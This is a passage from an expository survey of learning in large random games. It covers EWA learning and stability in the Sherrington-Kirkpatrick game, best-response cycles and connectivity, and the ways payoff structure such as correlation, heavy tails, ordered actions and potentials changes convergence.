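The players do much better than in most equilibria but end up about 8 per cent below the best outcome. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this result "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough option. No player could gain by switching alone, so the shortfall is a failure of coordination. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), which uses the symmetric game with 256 players as its baseline, also reports that learning freezes in such suboptimal states. The usual convergence guarantees for this type of learning do not apply, because each player's environment changes as the others learn.

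Short memories make the outcome worse. Suppose two players want to match but have chosen different actions. If each responds only to the last round, both switch every round and never match. In the full game at Γ = 1, players who remember only the last round fall into a similar cycle, in which about half of them switch every round. Averaging over more rounds removes these cycles.

A little randomness in players' choices raises the average payoff at Γ = 1, because it lets the group leave poor equilibria. The group then stays near one arrangement for a long time before moving to a completely different one. These stays lengthen as the game goes on, a slowing that physicists call "aging".

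It is also impossible to predict who will do well. Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran the same game from different starting points and compared each player's final payoffs. The correlation between runs approached zero as the number of players grew, so in large games a player who did well in one run had almost no advantage in another.

As Γ falls, learning settles less often. Strategies change chaotically at moderately positive and moderately negative Γ, and go through approximate cycles when Γ is close to −1. Players learn to choose both actions equally often only at Γ = −1, with long memories and some randomness.

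Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that the game is "unlearnable" and that only a planner with enormous computing power could find the best outcome. This is true of the exact optimum, for which known methods need time exponential in p. But they cite an algorithm in a note that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time proportional to p². A planner who knew all the J_ij could therefore do better than the learners using ordinary computing power. The players' larger difficulty is that each sees only their own payoffs. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also say that more sophisticated learning rules would hardly help, but they do not test any.

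In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026) uses the game to argue that large economies need not reach equilibrium. He describes models of this kind as plausible scenarios and accepts that economic data have not yet clearly supported any precise prediction from them.

### From payoff tables to a learning equation

The original game assumes that no player has a built-in preference for either action. Desmond Chan and Tobias Galla show what this assumption means in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (July 2026), starting from ordinary two-by-two payoff tables.

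For each opponent j, let A⁺_ij be what player i gains by choosing +1 instead of −1 when j chooses +1, and let A⁻_ij be the same gain when j chooses −1. These two numbers contain everything that matters for i's choice, and they can be rewritten as

A_ij = (A⁺_ij − A⁻_ij)/2, B_ij = (A⁺_ij + A⁻_ij)/2.

A_ij measures how much i wants to match j. B_ij is i's bias, the gain from choosing +1 when j chooses both actions equally often.

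In the two-by-two game from the first section, let Top and Left be +1. Row gains 2 by choosing Top if Column plays Left and loses 2 if Column plays Right, so A = 2 and B = 0 for Row. Column gains 2 by choosing Left if Row plays Top and loses 3 if Row plays Bottom, so A = 2.5 and B = −0.5 for Column. Both players want to match the other's sign, and Column has a slight bias towards Right. The SK game of Garnier-Brun and colleagues is the special case in which every B_ij is zero and A_ij = 2J_ij.

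Let m_i be the probability that player i chooses +1 minus the probability of −1. It is zero for a player who randomises evenly, and 1 or −1 for one who always uses the same action. If the players learn by EWA in small steps, and time is measured in suitable units, then

dm_i/dt = (1 − m_i²) [Σ_j A_ij m_j + h_i − (α/β) ln((1 + m_i)/(1 − m_i))],

where h_i = Σ_j B_ij is the player's total bias. The first two terms in the bracket are the current payoff advantage of +1, and the logarithm is the same memory-loss term as in the EWA equation for two players. The A_ij have variance σ²/(p − 1), and Γ is the correlation between A_ij and A_ji.

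### Why everyone randomises evenly without bias

If there is no bias and everyone randomises evenly, +1 and −1 earn the same, so nobody has a reason to change. Whether small departures from this state grow depends on the memory-loss ratio. When all the m_i are small, the logarithm is close to 2m_i and the equation becomes

dm_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij m_j − 2(α/β) m_i.

The first term can amplify a shared pattern of departures, in which each player's lean towards one action encourages the others', while the second makes every departure shrink. The fastest growth that the first term can produce is the largest real part of the eigenvalues of the matrix A. For a large random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues fill an ellipse that extends to (1 + Γ)σ along the real axis. Memory loss therefore wins if α/β exceeds

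(1 + Γ)σ/2.

The critical ratio is zero at Γ = −1, σ/2 at Γ = 0 and σ at Γ = 1. Any memory loss is therefore enough in the zero-sum case, as in the pairwise zero-sum games of Leonte and colleagues. In the fully reciprocal case, players encourage each other's preferences, so they have to forget faster. One formula in Chan and Galla's appendix divides by 1 + Γ where it should multiply, but their critical ratio is correct and agrees with the critical level of randomness that Garnier-Brun and colleagues derived earlier.

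This calculation covers only small departures. For larger ones, we can use the quantity V = −Σ_i ln(1 − m_i²), which is zero when everyone randomises evenly and positive otherwise. The learning equation gives

dV/dt = 2 Σ_i Σ_j m_i A_ij m_j − 2(α/β) Σ_i m_i ln((1 + m_i)/(1 − m_i)).

In a large game, the first term is at most 2σ√(2(1 + Γ)) Σ_i m_i², and memory loss subtracts at least 4(α/β) Σ_i m_i². V therefore falls to zero from any mixed starting point if α/β exceeds σ√((1 + Γ)/2). This bound equals the critical ratio at Γ = −1 and Γ = 1. At Γ = 0, the bound is 0.71σ and the critical ratio is 0.5σ. For α/β between these two values, the evidence that every starting point leads to even randomisation comes from simulations.

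If adding players doesn't change the size of the payoffs in each pairwise game, σ and the critical ratio both grow like the square root of the number of opponents. With 100 players, Γ = 0 and A_ij of variance one, the critical ratio is about 5.

### How individual preferences stabilise learning

Chan and Galla let the B_ij be random too, with mean zero and variance Δ²/(p − 1). Each player then has a fixed preference for one action, and the preferred action varies from player to player. When everyone else plays both actions with equal probability, a player earns more from the preferred action, so equal randomisation is no longer a resting point.

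When memory loss is fast enough, learning still converges to a unique fixed point, but strategies there vary from player to player. If the biases are small, most players still choose both actions almost equally often. If the biases are large, most players nearly always use their preferred action.

These strong preferences make learning more stable, because disturbances die out more easily when many players barely respond to them. Ignoring feedback through the other players, a small change in payoffs moves a player's strategy by an amount proportional to 1 − m_i². A player who uses one action 95 per cent of the time has m_i = 0.9 or −0.9, and so responds only 19 per cent as strongly as one who randomises evenly.

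Chan and Galla use dynamical mean-field theory to find the stability boundary. Solving their equations numerically for Δ = σ, when biases are as large as the interactions between players, gives these critical ratios:

| Γ | Critical α/β without bias | Critical α/β with Δ = σ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50σ | about 0.20σ |
| 1 | σ | about 0.44σ |

When Γ = 0, Δ = σ and the ratio is just above its critical value, about three-quarters of the players use one of their actions more than 90 per cent of the time. Without bias, all players would use each action half the time at any ratio above the critical value.

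The case Δ = σ is the natural one if all the payoffs are random. If the four payoffs in a player's two-by-two table are independent and have equal variance, then so are A⁺_ij and A⁻_ij. Half their sum and half their difference therefore have equal variance, which means Δ = σ. For Δ = 0, the two actions must earn exactly the same on average in every pairwise game. The unbiased game is therefore a special case, and it needs more memory loss for stability than a typical collection of two-by-two games.

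Garnier-Brun and colleagues had expected their main results to hold if players had small individual preferences, and players to follow strong ones. This is consistent with Chan and Galla's results, since a small bias moves the boundary and the strategies only slightly. But with any bias, players no longer randomise exactly evenly.

The two-action result can also be used to check theories for many actions. With payoffs of variance one, Hussain and Belardinelli's critical ratio at Γ = 0 is √(ek/N) for k opponents and N actions. At N = 2 this is about 1.17√k, whereas Chan and Galla's equations give about 0.20√k for large k. The formula for many actions therefore greatly overstates instability when players have only two actions.

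### What happens in simulations

Chan and Galla tested their boundary in games with 100 players. For each combination of Γ and α/β, they drew 20 games and ran each from 40 starting points for up to 50,000 steps. They recorded whether the runs of each game all reached the same fixed point, reached different fixed points, or all failed to converge.

On the stable side of the boundary, nearly every game had a unique fixed point, with or without bias. On the other side, learning usually did not settle when Γ was negative and usually reached one of several fixed points when Γ was positive.

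In one unbiased game with Γ = −0.5 and σ = 1, where the critical ratio is 0.25, all the players ended up randomising evenly at α/β = 0.3, but their strategies kept fluctuating at α/β = 0.1. In an example with bias Δ = 0.5, learning settled at α/β = 0.2, which would be too low for stability without bias.

The boundary between many fixed points and endless fluctuation is less certain than the boundary of the stable region. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that small groups can reach fixed points that large groups practically never reach. In their simulations with 128 players and long memories, some games settled even at Γ = 0. For very large groups with little randomness, their calculations suggest that learning is chaotic below about Γ = 0.8. They also suggest that above this value strategies fluctuate around lasting averages and reach true fixed points only at Γ = 1. The many fixed points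 that Chan and Galla saw at smaller positive Γ may therefore be due to their group size of 100.

Chan and Galla also write that chaos is increasingly looking like the norm in competitive games. In their simulations, many competitive games don't settle within 50,000 steps when memory loss is slow, but Chan and Galla don't measure whether the motion is chaotic. Realistic biases would shrink the range of memory-loss ratios in which this motion occurs.

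### When players may abstain

In a second version of the game, some players, whom Chan and Galla call speculators, can sit out a round. The others, called producers, must always play. Each player has only one way of playing, and two players earn payoffs from each other only in rounds when both play. Speculators learn whether playing earns more than a fixed cost of taking part.

This version has the same three kinds of behaviour. Replacing speculators with producers usually makes learning more stable. Producers always do the same thing, so they give each speculator a constant advantage or disadvantage from playing, like a bias. A higher cost of taking part also stabilises learning, because speculators play less often.

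When taking part is costly, adding speculators can either destabilize or stabilize learning. At Γ = −0.5 and α/β = 0.01, with a moderate cost, learning is stable when there are few speculators, unstable when there are more, and stable again when nearly everyone is a speculator. At first, each added speculator is another player who responds to changes and passes them on. But once few producers are left, speculators rarely find it worthwhile to play, so they respond little to changes in payoffs and have little effect on anyone else. Chan and Galla found the same return to stability in simulations with 100 players.

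## Best-response paths and cycles

Under the simplest adjustment rule, players take turns, and each switches to the best response to what the others are currently doing. They don't randomize, remember past play or look ahead. Only the ranking of payoffs matters, so we can represent play as a graph and count its cycles. These cycles help to predict when more realistic learning rules fail to converge.

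### A four-by-four game

In each cell, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 9, 2 | 3, 8 | 1, 5 | 4, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 8 | 7, 3 | 5, 7 | 6, 4 |
| **Row 3** | 5, 1 | 4, 6 | 8, 9 | 9, 2 |
| **Row 4** | 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 5 |

The best-response graph of a two-player game has one point for each action of each player, and an arrow leads from each action to the opponent's best response. The arrows here follow the same pattern as in an example by Pangallo and colleagues:

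- Row 1 → Column 2 → Row 2 → Column 1 → Row 1
- Row 3 → Column 3 → Row 3
- Row 4 → Column 1
- Column 4 → Row 3

If Row starts with 1 and Column moves next, Column switches to 2, which earns Column 8. Row then answers with 2, Column with 1, and Row with 1, and the same four replies repeat forever. If Row starts with 3 instead, Column replies with 3, and they reach the pure equilibrium (3, 3), where neither player wants to change.

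The outcome can depend on which player moves first. If Row starts at 3 and Column starts at 2, play reaches the equilibrium when Column moves first and enters the cycle when Row moves first. Five of the eight actions lead into the cycle, so from a random start with a random first mover, play cycles with probability 5/8.

Without ties, exactly one arrow leaves each action, so every path ends in a loop and no two loops share an action. A loop is a pure equilibrium if each player uses one action in it, and a cycle if each uses at least two. In a large random game, the number of arrows pointing to an action is roughly Poisson with mean one, so about 37 per cent of actions are not a best response to any single action and therefore lie on no loop.

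### Counting the loops

Let ℓ be the number of actions that each player uses in a loop. To build a possible loop, we list ℓ of Row's actions and ℓ of Column's in order, then divide by ℓ because a loop has no starting point. There are (N(N − 1)…(N − ℓ + 1))²/ℓ possibilities. Each one requires 2ℓ particular best responses. With independent payoffs, each of these has probability 1/N, independently of the others. The average number of loops of length ℓ is therefore

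(1/ℓ) × [(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − (ℓ − 1)/N)]² ≈ (1/ℓ) e^(−ℓ²/N).

For short loops this is close to 1/ℓ, and it becomes negligible once ℓ is well above √N. The sum of 1/ℓ up to √N grows like (1/2) ln N, and Karelas and colleagues prove that the average number of loops does too. The exact average is somewhat larger than (1/2) ln N, at 2.7 loops for N = 100 and 3.8 for N = 1,000. On average, one of these loops is a pure equilibrium.

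The number of loops of fixed length ℓ tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1/ℓ, so 39 per cent of large games have a loop of length 2, in which each player uses two actions. The longest loop has a length of order √N. By the formula above, at most about 11 per cent of large games have a loop in which each player uses more than √N actions.

Karelas and colleagues also compare other relations between the two players' payoffs. The totals in the table include pure equilibria and, except in the last row, give only the leading term.

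| Payoffs | Average number of loops | Length of the longest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, antisymmetric or zero-sum | (1/2) ln N | of order √N |
| Symmetric | (3/4) ln N | of order √N |
| Identical | N²/(2N − 1) | 1 |

Best-response cycles of a given length are about as common in large zero-sum games as in large games with independent payoffs. But best-response play converges less often in large zero-sum games, because they almost never have a pure equilibrium for it to reach.

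In a symmetric game, swapping the players' roles turns every loop into its mirror image, and some loops are their own mirror image. These loops need only ℓ independent best responses instead of 2ℓ, and they add the extra (1/4) ln N. Halfway round such a loop, after ℓ arrows, the other player must be playing the starting action. Each arrow switches players, so ℓ must be odd.

With identical payoffs, each reply raises both players' payoff, so no cycle is possible. Paths to equilibrium are also short. With N actions per player, the average number of paths with k arrows is about 2N/k!, so even when N is 1,000, the longest path rarely has more than seven arrows.

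### Why two players usually miss the equilibrium

With independent payoffs, about 63 per cent of large games have a pure equilibrium, but two players who take turns seldom reach one. After the first reply, each new reply completes a pure equilibrium with probability 1/N, because the player's best response must be the action they played last. The players would need about N replies to have a good chance of this, but they return to an earlier action after about √(πN) replies on average, and if it is not the player's last action, they enter a longer cycle. The chance of ending at a pure equilibrium is therefore about √(π/N). The exact chance is 48 per cent at N = 10 and 17 per cent at N = 100. Karelas and colleagues credit Heinrich and colleagues with calculating the probability of ending in each kind of cycle.

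Players are more likely to reach an equilibrium if they sometimes accept an improvement that isn't the best one. In the four-by-four game, suppose both play 2 and Column is about to move. Column's best response is action 1, which earns 8 and continues the cycle. Action 3 earns 7, still better than the current payoff of 3, and Row's best response to it leads to the equilibrium. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza proved that in large two-player games with a pure equilibrium, such better-response play reaches one with high probability, while best-response play fails to.

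### Do cycles predict whether learning settles?

Most learning rules are less abrupt than best response. To find out whether its cycles matter for them too, Pangallo and colleagues drew 1,000 games with N = 20 and Γ = 0, and ran six rules from 100 random starting points in each game:

- reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that earn more than they have come to expect
- fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of their opponent's past actions
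- two-population replicator dynamics
- EWA based on the opponent's mixed strategy
- EWA based on one observed action at a time
- level-k learning, in which players assume that their opponent uses EWA and respond to the strategy they forecast

The predictor of failure is the number of actions per player on cycles, divided by the sum of that number and the number of pure equilibria. For the four-by-four game it gives 2/3, close to the true value of 5/8. The difference arises because the predictor ignores actions that lead into a cycle without being part of it.

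They grouped games with the same number of loops of each length and compared the prediction for each group with the share of runs that failed to settle. The weighted R², the share of variation between groups that the prediction accounts for, was above 0.75 for all six rules.

Cycles become more common as games grow. At N = 30 and Γ = 0, 36 per cent of games have only cycles, 48 per cent have both cycles and pure equilibria, and 16 per cent have only pure equilibria. Opposed interests also make cycles more common. At N = 10 and Γ = −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of games are free of cycles, compared with 39 per cent at Γ = 0, calculated from a formula by Wiese and Heinrich.

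### Where the predictor fails

Near-ties cause many of the errors. Against Row 2, for example, the payoff is 8 for Column 1 and 7 for Column 3, so a player who averages over past play might choose Column 3 and leave the cycle. Pangallo and colleagues checked this explanation with their zero-one games from the first section, which remove near-ties but keep every arrow. In those games, the correlation rose almost to one for every rule except fictitious play.

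Fictitious play often settles on a mixed equilibrium, which best-response play can't do, so the predictor overstates how often fictitious play fails. The predictor understated how often replicator dynamics failed in games with 50 or more actions, because some runs reached the limits of the computer's precision before finding an equilibrium.

The predictor also weakens as games grow. R² was above 0.9 at N = 5 and lower at N = 50, though still above 0.6 for most rules. The most common pattern at N = 50 is one pure equilibrium and one two-action cycle, which together involve only three of each player's 50 actions, so the payoffs of the other 47 have more influence on learning. The predictor overstates failure for EWA at Γ = 0 from about N = 30.

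Grouping the games also hides differences between games with the same loops. When Pangallo and colleagues compared each game with its zero-one version, the correlation between the two failure rates ranged from 0.35 for fictitious play to 0.65 for replicator dynamics. The graph is therefore a good guide to the average over many games but only a modest guide to any particular game.

Whether EWA converges also depends on its parameters. For some values of memory loss (α) and intensity of choice (β), it settles at a near-uniform fixed point whether or not the game has best-response cycles. Pangallo and colleagues deliberately chose values that avoid this. Their β/α is about nine times the value at which that point becomes unstable for large N at Γ = 0.

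When learning fails to converge, it usually becomes chaotic instead of following the best-response cycle. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that cycles are a sign of a more complicated structure in the payoffs that makes convergence difficult, but do not identify this structure.

### More players and the order of play

With three or more players, each point in the best-response graph is an outcome, a combination of all players' actions. An arrow leaves an outcome for each player who could gain by switching actions. Several arrows can leave the same outcome, and the order of play determines which one the players follow.

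If the players move in a fixed rotation, each situation still has only one successor, as in a two-player game, and play is likely to repeat itself before it reaches an equilibrium. Wiese and Heinrich calculated the share of games in which rotation leads to a pure equilibrium from every starting point. When each player has two actions, the share is 87.5 per cent for two-player games and 70 per cent for three-player games, and it approaches zero as games get larger.

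A random order allows play to leave a cycle wherever any player has a profitable way out. It can get stuck only in a trap, a set of outcomes that no arrow leaves and that contains no pure equilibrium. In games with two actions each, the smallest trap has four outcomes, in which two players chase each other as in matching pennies and nobody else wants to move. The two players' payoffs have the right pattern with probability 1/8, and each of the other p − 2 players is content at all four outcomes with probability 1/16. There are C(p, 2) pairs of players and 2^(p−2) combinations of the others' actions, so the average number of these traps is

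C(p, 2) / (8 × 8^(p−2)).

In random games with two actions per player, the average number of four-outcome traps (cycles that best-response play cannot leave) is 0.125 for two players, 0.047 for three and about three in ten million for ten. It falls because players outside the cycle must have no reason to switch actions at any of the four outcomes. The average number of pure equilibria is one for any number of players. Larger traps need a separate argument. For games with many players and two actions each, Amiet and colleagues proved that random-order play reaches a pure equilibrium with high probability if the game has one.

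*Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* extends this result to payoffs with ties, for any probability of a tie strictly between zero and one. The proof also covers a walk that changes a random player's action at each step, regardless of payoffs, until it reaches an equilibrium. Even this walk usually finds an equilibrium before it enters a trap, so the result depends more on the rarity of traps than on how players choose their actions.

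### Games in which every equilibrium is within reach

In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), Johnston, Savery and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and a path of best responses leads from every outcome that isn't a pure equilibrium to every one that is. They prove that among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that aren't connected shrinks exponentially with the number of players, p. This holds even if the number of actions grows with p, as long as it is at most a small multiple of √(p/ln p).

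Connected games still have cycles. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share without any cycle is at most e^(−cp2^p) for some positive constant c. A typical game with many players therefore has cycles, but best-response paths lead out of them.

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies games with a fixed number of players, p, as the number of actions per player, N, grows. The calculation works backwards from a pure equilibrium. A line is a set of N outcomes that differ only in one player's action, and all its arrows point to that player's best response. The equilibrium lies on p lines, and all the other outcomes on them lead to it. Each of these outcomes also lies on p − 1 other lines, and is the best response on each with probability 1/N. Since a line has N − 1 such outcomes, it leads back to about p − 1 further lines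 on average.

The search backwards therefore grows like a family tree in which the number of children is Poisson with mean p − 1. The probability η that one line's descendants die out is the smallest positive solution of

η = e^((p−1)(η−1)).

For three players, η is 0.203. All three lines through an equilibrium die out with probability 0.203³, so about 0.8 per cent of pure equilibria can be reached from only a few outcomes. Because a game may have several equilibria, the share of games with at least one such isolated equilibrium is higher, at 1.3 per cent of games that have a pure equilibrium. With four players, that share falls to 0.002 per cent.

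Most of the exceptional three-player games also have another equilibrium that every other outcome can reach. By the same formulas, only about 0.5 per cent of large three-player games with a pure equilibrium lack such an equilibrium.

Two-player games are different because each line leads back to only one other line on average, and a family tree with an average of one child per person always dies out. Nearly every pure equilibrium is therefore isolated, and the share of connected games tends to zero.

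### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied rules under which players know only their own payoffs and the last outcome, and always respond to the same information with the same probabilities. They proved that no such rule leads to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The theorem holds for four or more players, and for three players with at least three actions each.

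A four-player example shows why. Players 3 and 4 want to match each other's action. If they both choose action 1, players 1 and 2 play matching pennies. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each prefer action 1, regardless of what the other does. In the only pure equilibrium, players 3 and 4 choose action 2 and players 1 and 2 choose action 1.

Suppose a rule of this kind always found a pure equilibrium. A player who is playing a best response would then have to stay put, because the others' payoffs could make the current outcome the game's only equilibrium. The player can't see those payoffs, so they must behave the same way whatever the payoffs are. If players 3 and 4 both start on action 1, each is playing a best response, so they stay there forever. Players 1 and 2 keep playing matching pennies, and play never reaches the equilibrium.

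The theorem concerns every game, whereas connectivity holds in nearly all of them. The economist H. Peyton Young studied a rule called best response with inertia, under which each player in each period either plays a best response to the last outcome or, with some fixed probability, repeats the previous action. He proved that this rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one whenever arrows lead from every outcome to some pure equilibrium. Inertia gives players a chance to move one at a time, whereas players who all respond at once can repeatedly fail to coordinate. Together, the two papers on connectivity imply that the rule reaches a pure equilibrium in nearly all games that have one and have many players, however many actions each player has.

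A slightly longer memory removes this obstacle. Johnston and colleagues note that some rules using the last two outcomes reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, even though each player still knows only their own payoffs.

Connectivity also makes equilibria fragile. If one player's mistake moves play away from an equilibrium, the arrows can lead from there to any other pure equilibrium, so even if we know that the players will settle again, we can't predict which equilibrium they will reach.

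### Convergence and chaos

These theorems are compatible with the claim by Sanders and colleagues that chaos is the norm in games with many players, because the two sets of results concern different games and different learning rules.

The connectivity theorems assume that payoffs are independent and that a pure equilibrium exists. In simulations, Sanders and colleagues found chaos mainly at negative Γ, where a typical large game has no pure equilibrium.

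Random-order play also escapes from cycles by chance, while the EWA simulations were deterministic. An EWA path that circles in one region may never take an exit that a random mover would eventually take. A game can therefore be connected and still have a chaotic attractor under EWA.

The two literatures also study different limits. The theory of EWA with many actions fixes the number of players and adjusts the intensity of choice as the number of actions grows, while connectivity becomes nearly universal only as players are added. Their results broadly agree for two-player games with many actions, which both cover. In these games, best-response play usually cycles and EWA with a long memory often fails to settle.

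The connectivity theorems show that play eventually converges, but not how soon. Young's proof relies on a small chance that the players follow one particular path to equilibrium. With ten players, two actions each and inertia of one half, the proof guarantees a probability of only about 10^(−3,083) that play reaches equilibrium within any 1,024 periods. The true probability is certainly much higher, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes.

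When players move in random order and payoffs are independent, we can roughly estimate how long play takes to reach an equilibrium. At each new outcome, the player who has just moved is playing a best response. The probability that the other p − 1 players are all doing so too is 1/N^(p−1), so play must visit about N^(p−1) new outcomes before it is likely to find an equilibrium. This estimate assumes that the payoffs at each new outcome are unrelated to the payoffs already encountered, which is reasonable early on but not exact.

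The estimate is 256 outcomes for games with five players and four actions each, one of the sizes that Sanders and colleagues simulated. They allowed 500,000 steps, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the chaos they found in games of that size. The payoff correlation and the learning rule are more likely causes.

With many players, time becomes the main obstacle. Thirty players with two actions each would need to visit about 540 million outcomes, which would take 17 years at one change of action per second. Research on convergence times is at an early stage. Johnston and colleagues leave open how long convergence takes and cite work by Hart and Mansour showing that adaptive rules can take a very long time to converge. *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* reports simulations with 15 players, in which best-response play needed fewer steps as ties became more common, because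 ties create more equilibria. The same researchers are still studying how the time depends on the size of the game.

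## How structure in the payoffs changes the results

When two players have independent payoffs and take turns choosing best responses, they usually end up in a cycle, even if the game has a pure equilibrium. Like most results about random games, this one depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real games. Players' interests may partly coincide, a few payoffs may be much larger than the rest, actions may have a natural order, and some strategies may be better than others.

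### Payoffs that sometimes coincide

In *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024) start with independent payoffs. Then, independently for each cell, they set Column's payoff equal to Row's with probability s. This makes the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs equal to s.

The same argument as for s = 1/2 in the first section gives an average of sN²/(2N − 1) + (1 − s) pure equilibria, which is 5.9 for N = 100 and s = 0.1. For any fixed positive s, a typical large game has close to sN/2 pure equilibria.

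The main theorem shows that, for any fixed positive s, players who take turns reach a pure equilibrium with probability tending to one as N grows. At s = 0, that probability tends to zero. The proof follows the path of best responses. Long before the path returns to an earlier action, it passes through m consecutive shared cells. Each reply in this run raises both players' payoffs, so by the end their common payoff is the largest of roughly mN draws. The next player compares it with only about N alternatives and finds a better one with probability at most 3/(m + 3). This probability tends to zero because longer runs appear as N grows.

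We can estimate how large the game has to be. Each reply lands on a shared cell with probability s. The payoff there is already the best of N for the player who moved, and it is also the best of N for the other player about half the time. Play therefore needs about 2/s replies to settle, and it has about √(πN) before it starts to cycle. This gives the following approximate chances of reaching a pure equilibrium:

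| Actions per player | Independent payoffs | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 98% |

Mimun and colleagues prove that the result still holds if s shrinks as N grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than any power of N. They don't determine what happens when s shrinks faster. By the estimate above, the result changes when s is near 1/√N, where play would reach an equilibrium in about 55 per cent of large games.

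The effect of correlation between players' payoffs depends on the form it takes. In the bivariate Gaussian ensemble, a cell that is one player's best response is also the other's with probability of about N^(−(1−Γ)/(1+Γ)). Play has about √N replies before it cycles, so a heuristic estimate is that it usually reaches an equilibrium only if Γ exceeds 1/3. This suggests that at Γ = 0.2, players who take turns would usually miss every pure equilibrium of a large Gaussian game, even though there are many. If the same correlation instead came from the players sharing the same payoff in a fifth of the cells, they would usually find one.

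### Heavy tails

Heavy tails don't change the number of pure equilibria when payoffs are independent, and Roberts's result for identical Cauchy payoffs suggests that they barely change how fast the number of mixed equilibria grows. But Hart and colleagues found that heavy tails make stable two-action mixtures much rarer.

Tails also determine how much players can rule out by reasoning about each other. Suppose each player expects the opponent to use one particular action. Actions that are not a best response to any action then drop out, followed by those that are best responses only to actions that have dropped out, and so on. Game theorists call the remaining actions point-rationalizable. In a two-player game without ties, they are exactly the actions on the loops of the best-response graph. A 2019 paper by Pei and Takahashi, which Mimun and colleagues cite, compares the number of these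 actions with the number of pure equilibria. With independent payoffs, the loop counts from the previous section give an average of about √(πN)/2 point-rationalizable actions per player, or roughly 9 when N = 100.

If players may also expect the opponent to mix, whether actions can be eliminated depends on the tails of the payoff distribution. Take any of Row's 100 actions in a Gaussian game, and suppose Column mixes equally over the 50 or so actions against which Row's action earns a positive payoff. That action then earns about 0.8 on average. Each of Row's other actions earns the average of some 50 unrelated payoffs, which is seldom above 0.4. The chosen action is therefore a best response to this mixture. The same argument works for every other action, so none can be eliminated.

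If all payoffs are positive and their distribution has such a heavy tail that the largest term in any sum exceeds the rest combined, the best response to a mixture is nearly always the best response to one of the actions in it. Mediocre actions therefore no longer survive by having a good average payoff, and about 91 of the 100 actions are eliminated again.

### Ordered actions

Actions such as prices, quantities and levels of effort have a natural order, and in many economic models a player's best response rises with the opponent's action. For example, a firm can often charge more when its rival does. In 2008, Satoru Takahashi studied random games restricted to those in which both players' best responses are nondecreasing.

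Games in which both players have nondecreasing best responses are extremely rare when payoffs are independent and each player has many actions. With N actions, a player has N^N possible patterns of best responses, of which only C(2N − 1, N) are nondecreasing. At N = 10, both players have a nondecreasing pattern in about one game in 12 billion.

These games always have a pure equilibrium, and players who take turns always reach one. Suppose Row starts at action 3 and, after Column's reply, moves up to action 5. Column's reply to 5 is at least as high as its reply to 3, so Row's next action is at least 5. Row's action never falls, and it eventually stops changing because there are finitely many actions. If Row's first move is down, the same argument applies in reverse.

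They also have more pure equilibria. All pairs of nondecreasing patterns are equally likely, so we can count the pairs that make each cell an equilibrium and add up the results. The average number of equilibria is

C(4N − 3, 2N − 2) / C(2N − 1, N)²,

which grows like √(πN/8). It is 2.1 for N = 10 and 6.3 for N = 100, compared with one when the best responses have no order.

### Potential and congestion games

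In a potential game, a single function of the outcome, called the potential, rises whenever one player gains by changing their action while the others keep theirs fixed. Best-response play therefore keeps raising the potential until it reaches a pure equilibrium. The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same payoff, and that payoff is the potential.

Potential games have no best-response cycles, so they are rare when there are many players. Johnston and colleagues note that games without cycles are also rare when there are many actions. In the strictest version, when a player switches actions, the potential changes by exactly that player's gain. This requires payoffs to satisfy exact equations, so payoffs drawn independently from continuous distributions produce such a game with probability zero.

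Applications produce potential games often because people share resources. Johnston and colleagues call them an appropriate model of congestion, which Robert Rosenthal analysed in 1973. Suppose p drivers choose between two roads, and each driver on road r has a delay c_r(k) when k drivers use it. If n_1 drivers use road 1 and n_2 use road 2, add up the delays as though the drivers had joined one at a time:

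c_1(1) + … + c_1(n_1) + c_2(1) + … + c_2(n_2).

When a driver moves from road 1 to road 2, the sum loses c_1(n_1) and gains c_2(n_2 + 1), so it changes by exactly as much as that driver's own delay. The negative of the sum is therefore a potential. With ten drivers, 20 delays determine all 10,240 payoffs, which links the payoffs by equations that independent draws would never satisfy.

The pure equilibria of a potential game depend only on its potential, so researchers study these games by drawing the potential at random. With two players who have N actions each, the equilibria are the same as if both players received the potential as their payoff, and there are about N/2 of them on average. Mimun and colleagues show that in a large game, the probability that play from a random start needs more than t moves to reach an equilibrium is 1/(t + 1)!. The average number of moves is e − 1, or about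 1.7.

*Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) examines which equilibrium the players reach through best responses. If Row moves first, only Column's starting action matters. On average, about 2.7 of Column's N starting actions lead to each of the best equilibria, and about one leads to each of the worst. With N = 100 and about 50 equilibria, the equilibrium reached ranks about 22nd among the equilibria on average, compared with 25th for one picked at random. Play reaches one of the five best about 13 per cent of the time. Best responses therefore lead to better equilibria only slightly more often, but even the worst equilibrium is good compared with all N² outcomes. Its rank among them is at most about N ln N, which is in the top 5 per cent when N = 100.

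A high potential means high payoffs only if the players' interests coincide. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. This is also a potential game, and its potential is highest when both defect.

### Test suites of designed games

*Run the GAMUT*, by Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues (2004), presented a suite of programs that generate games from many families, so that computer scientists could test their algorithms on varied games. They found surprisingly large differences in how the same algorithms performed across families, both in computing Nash equilibria and in learning to play repeated games. An algorithm's performance on games with independent payoffs is therefore a poor guide to its performance on other games.

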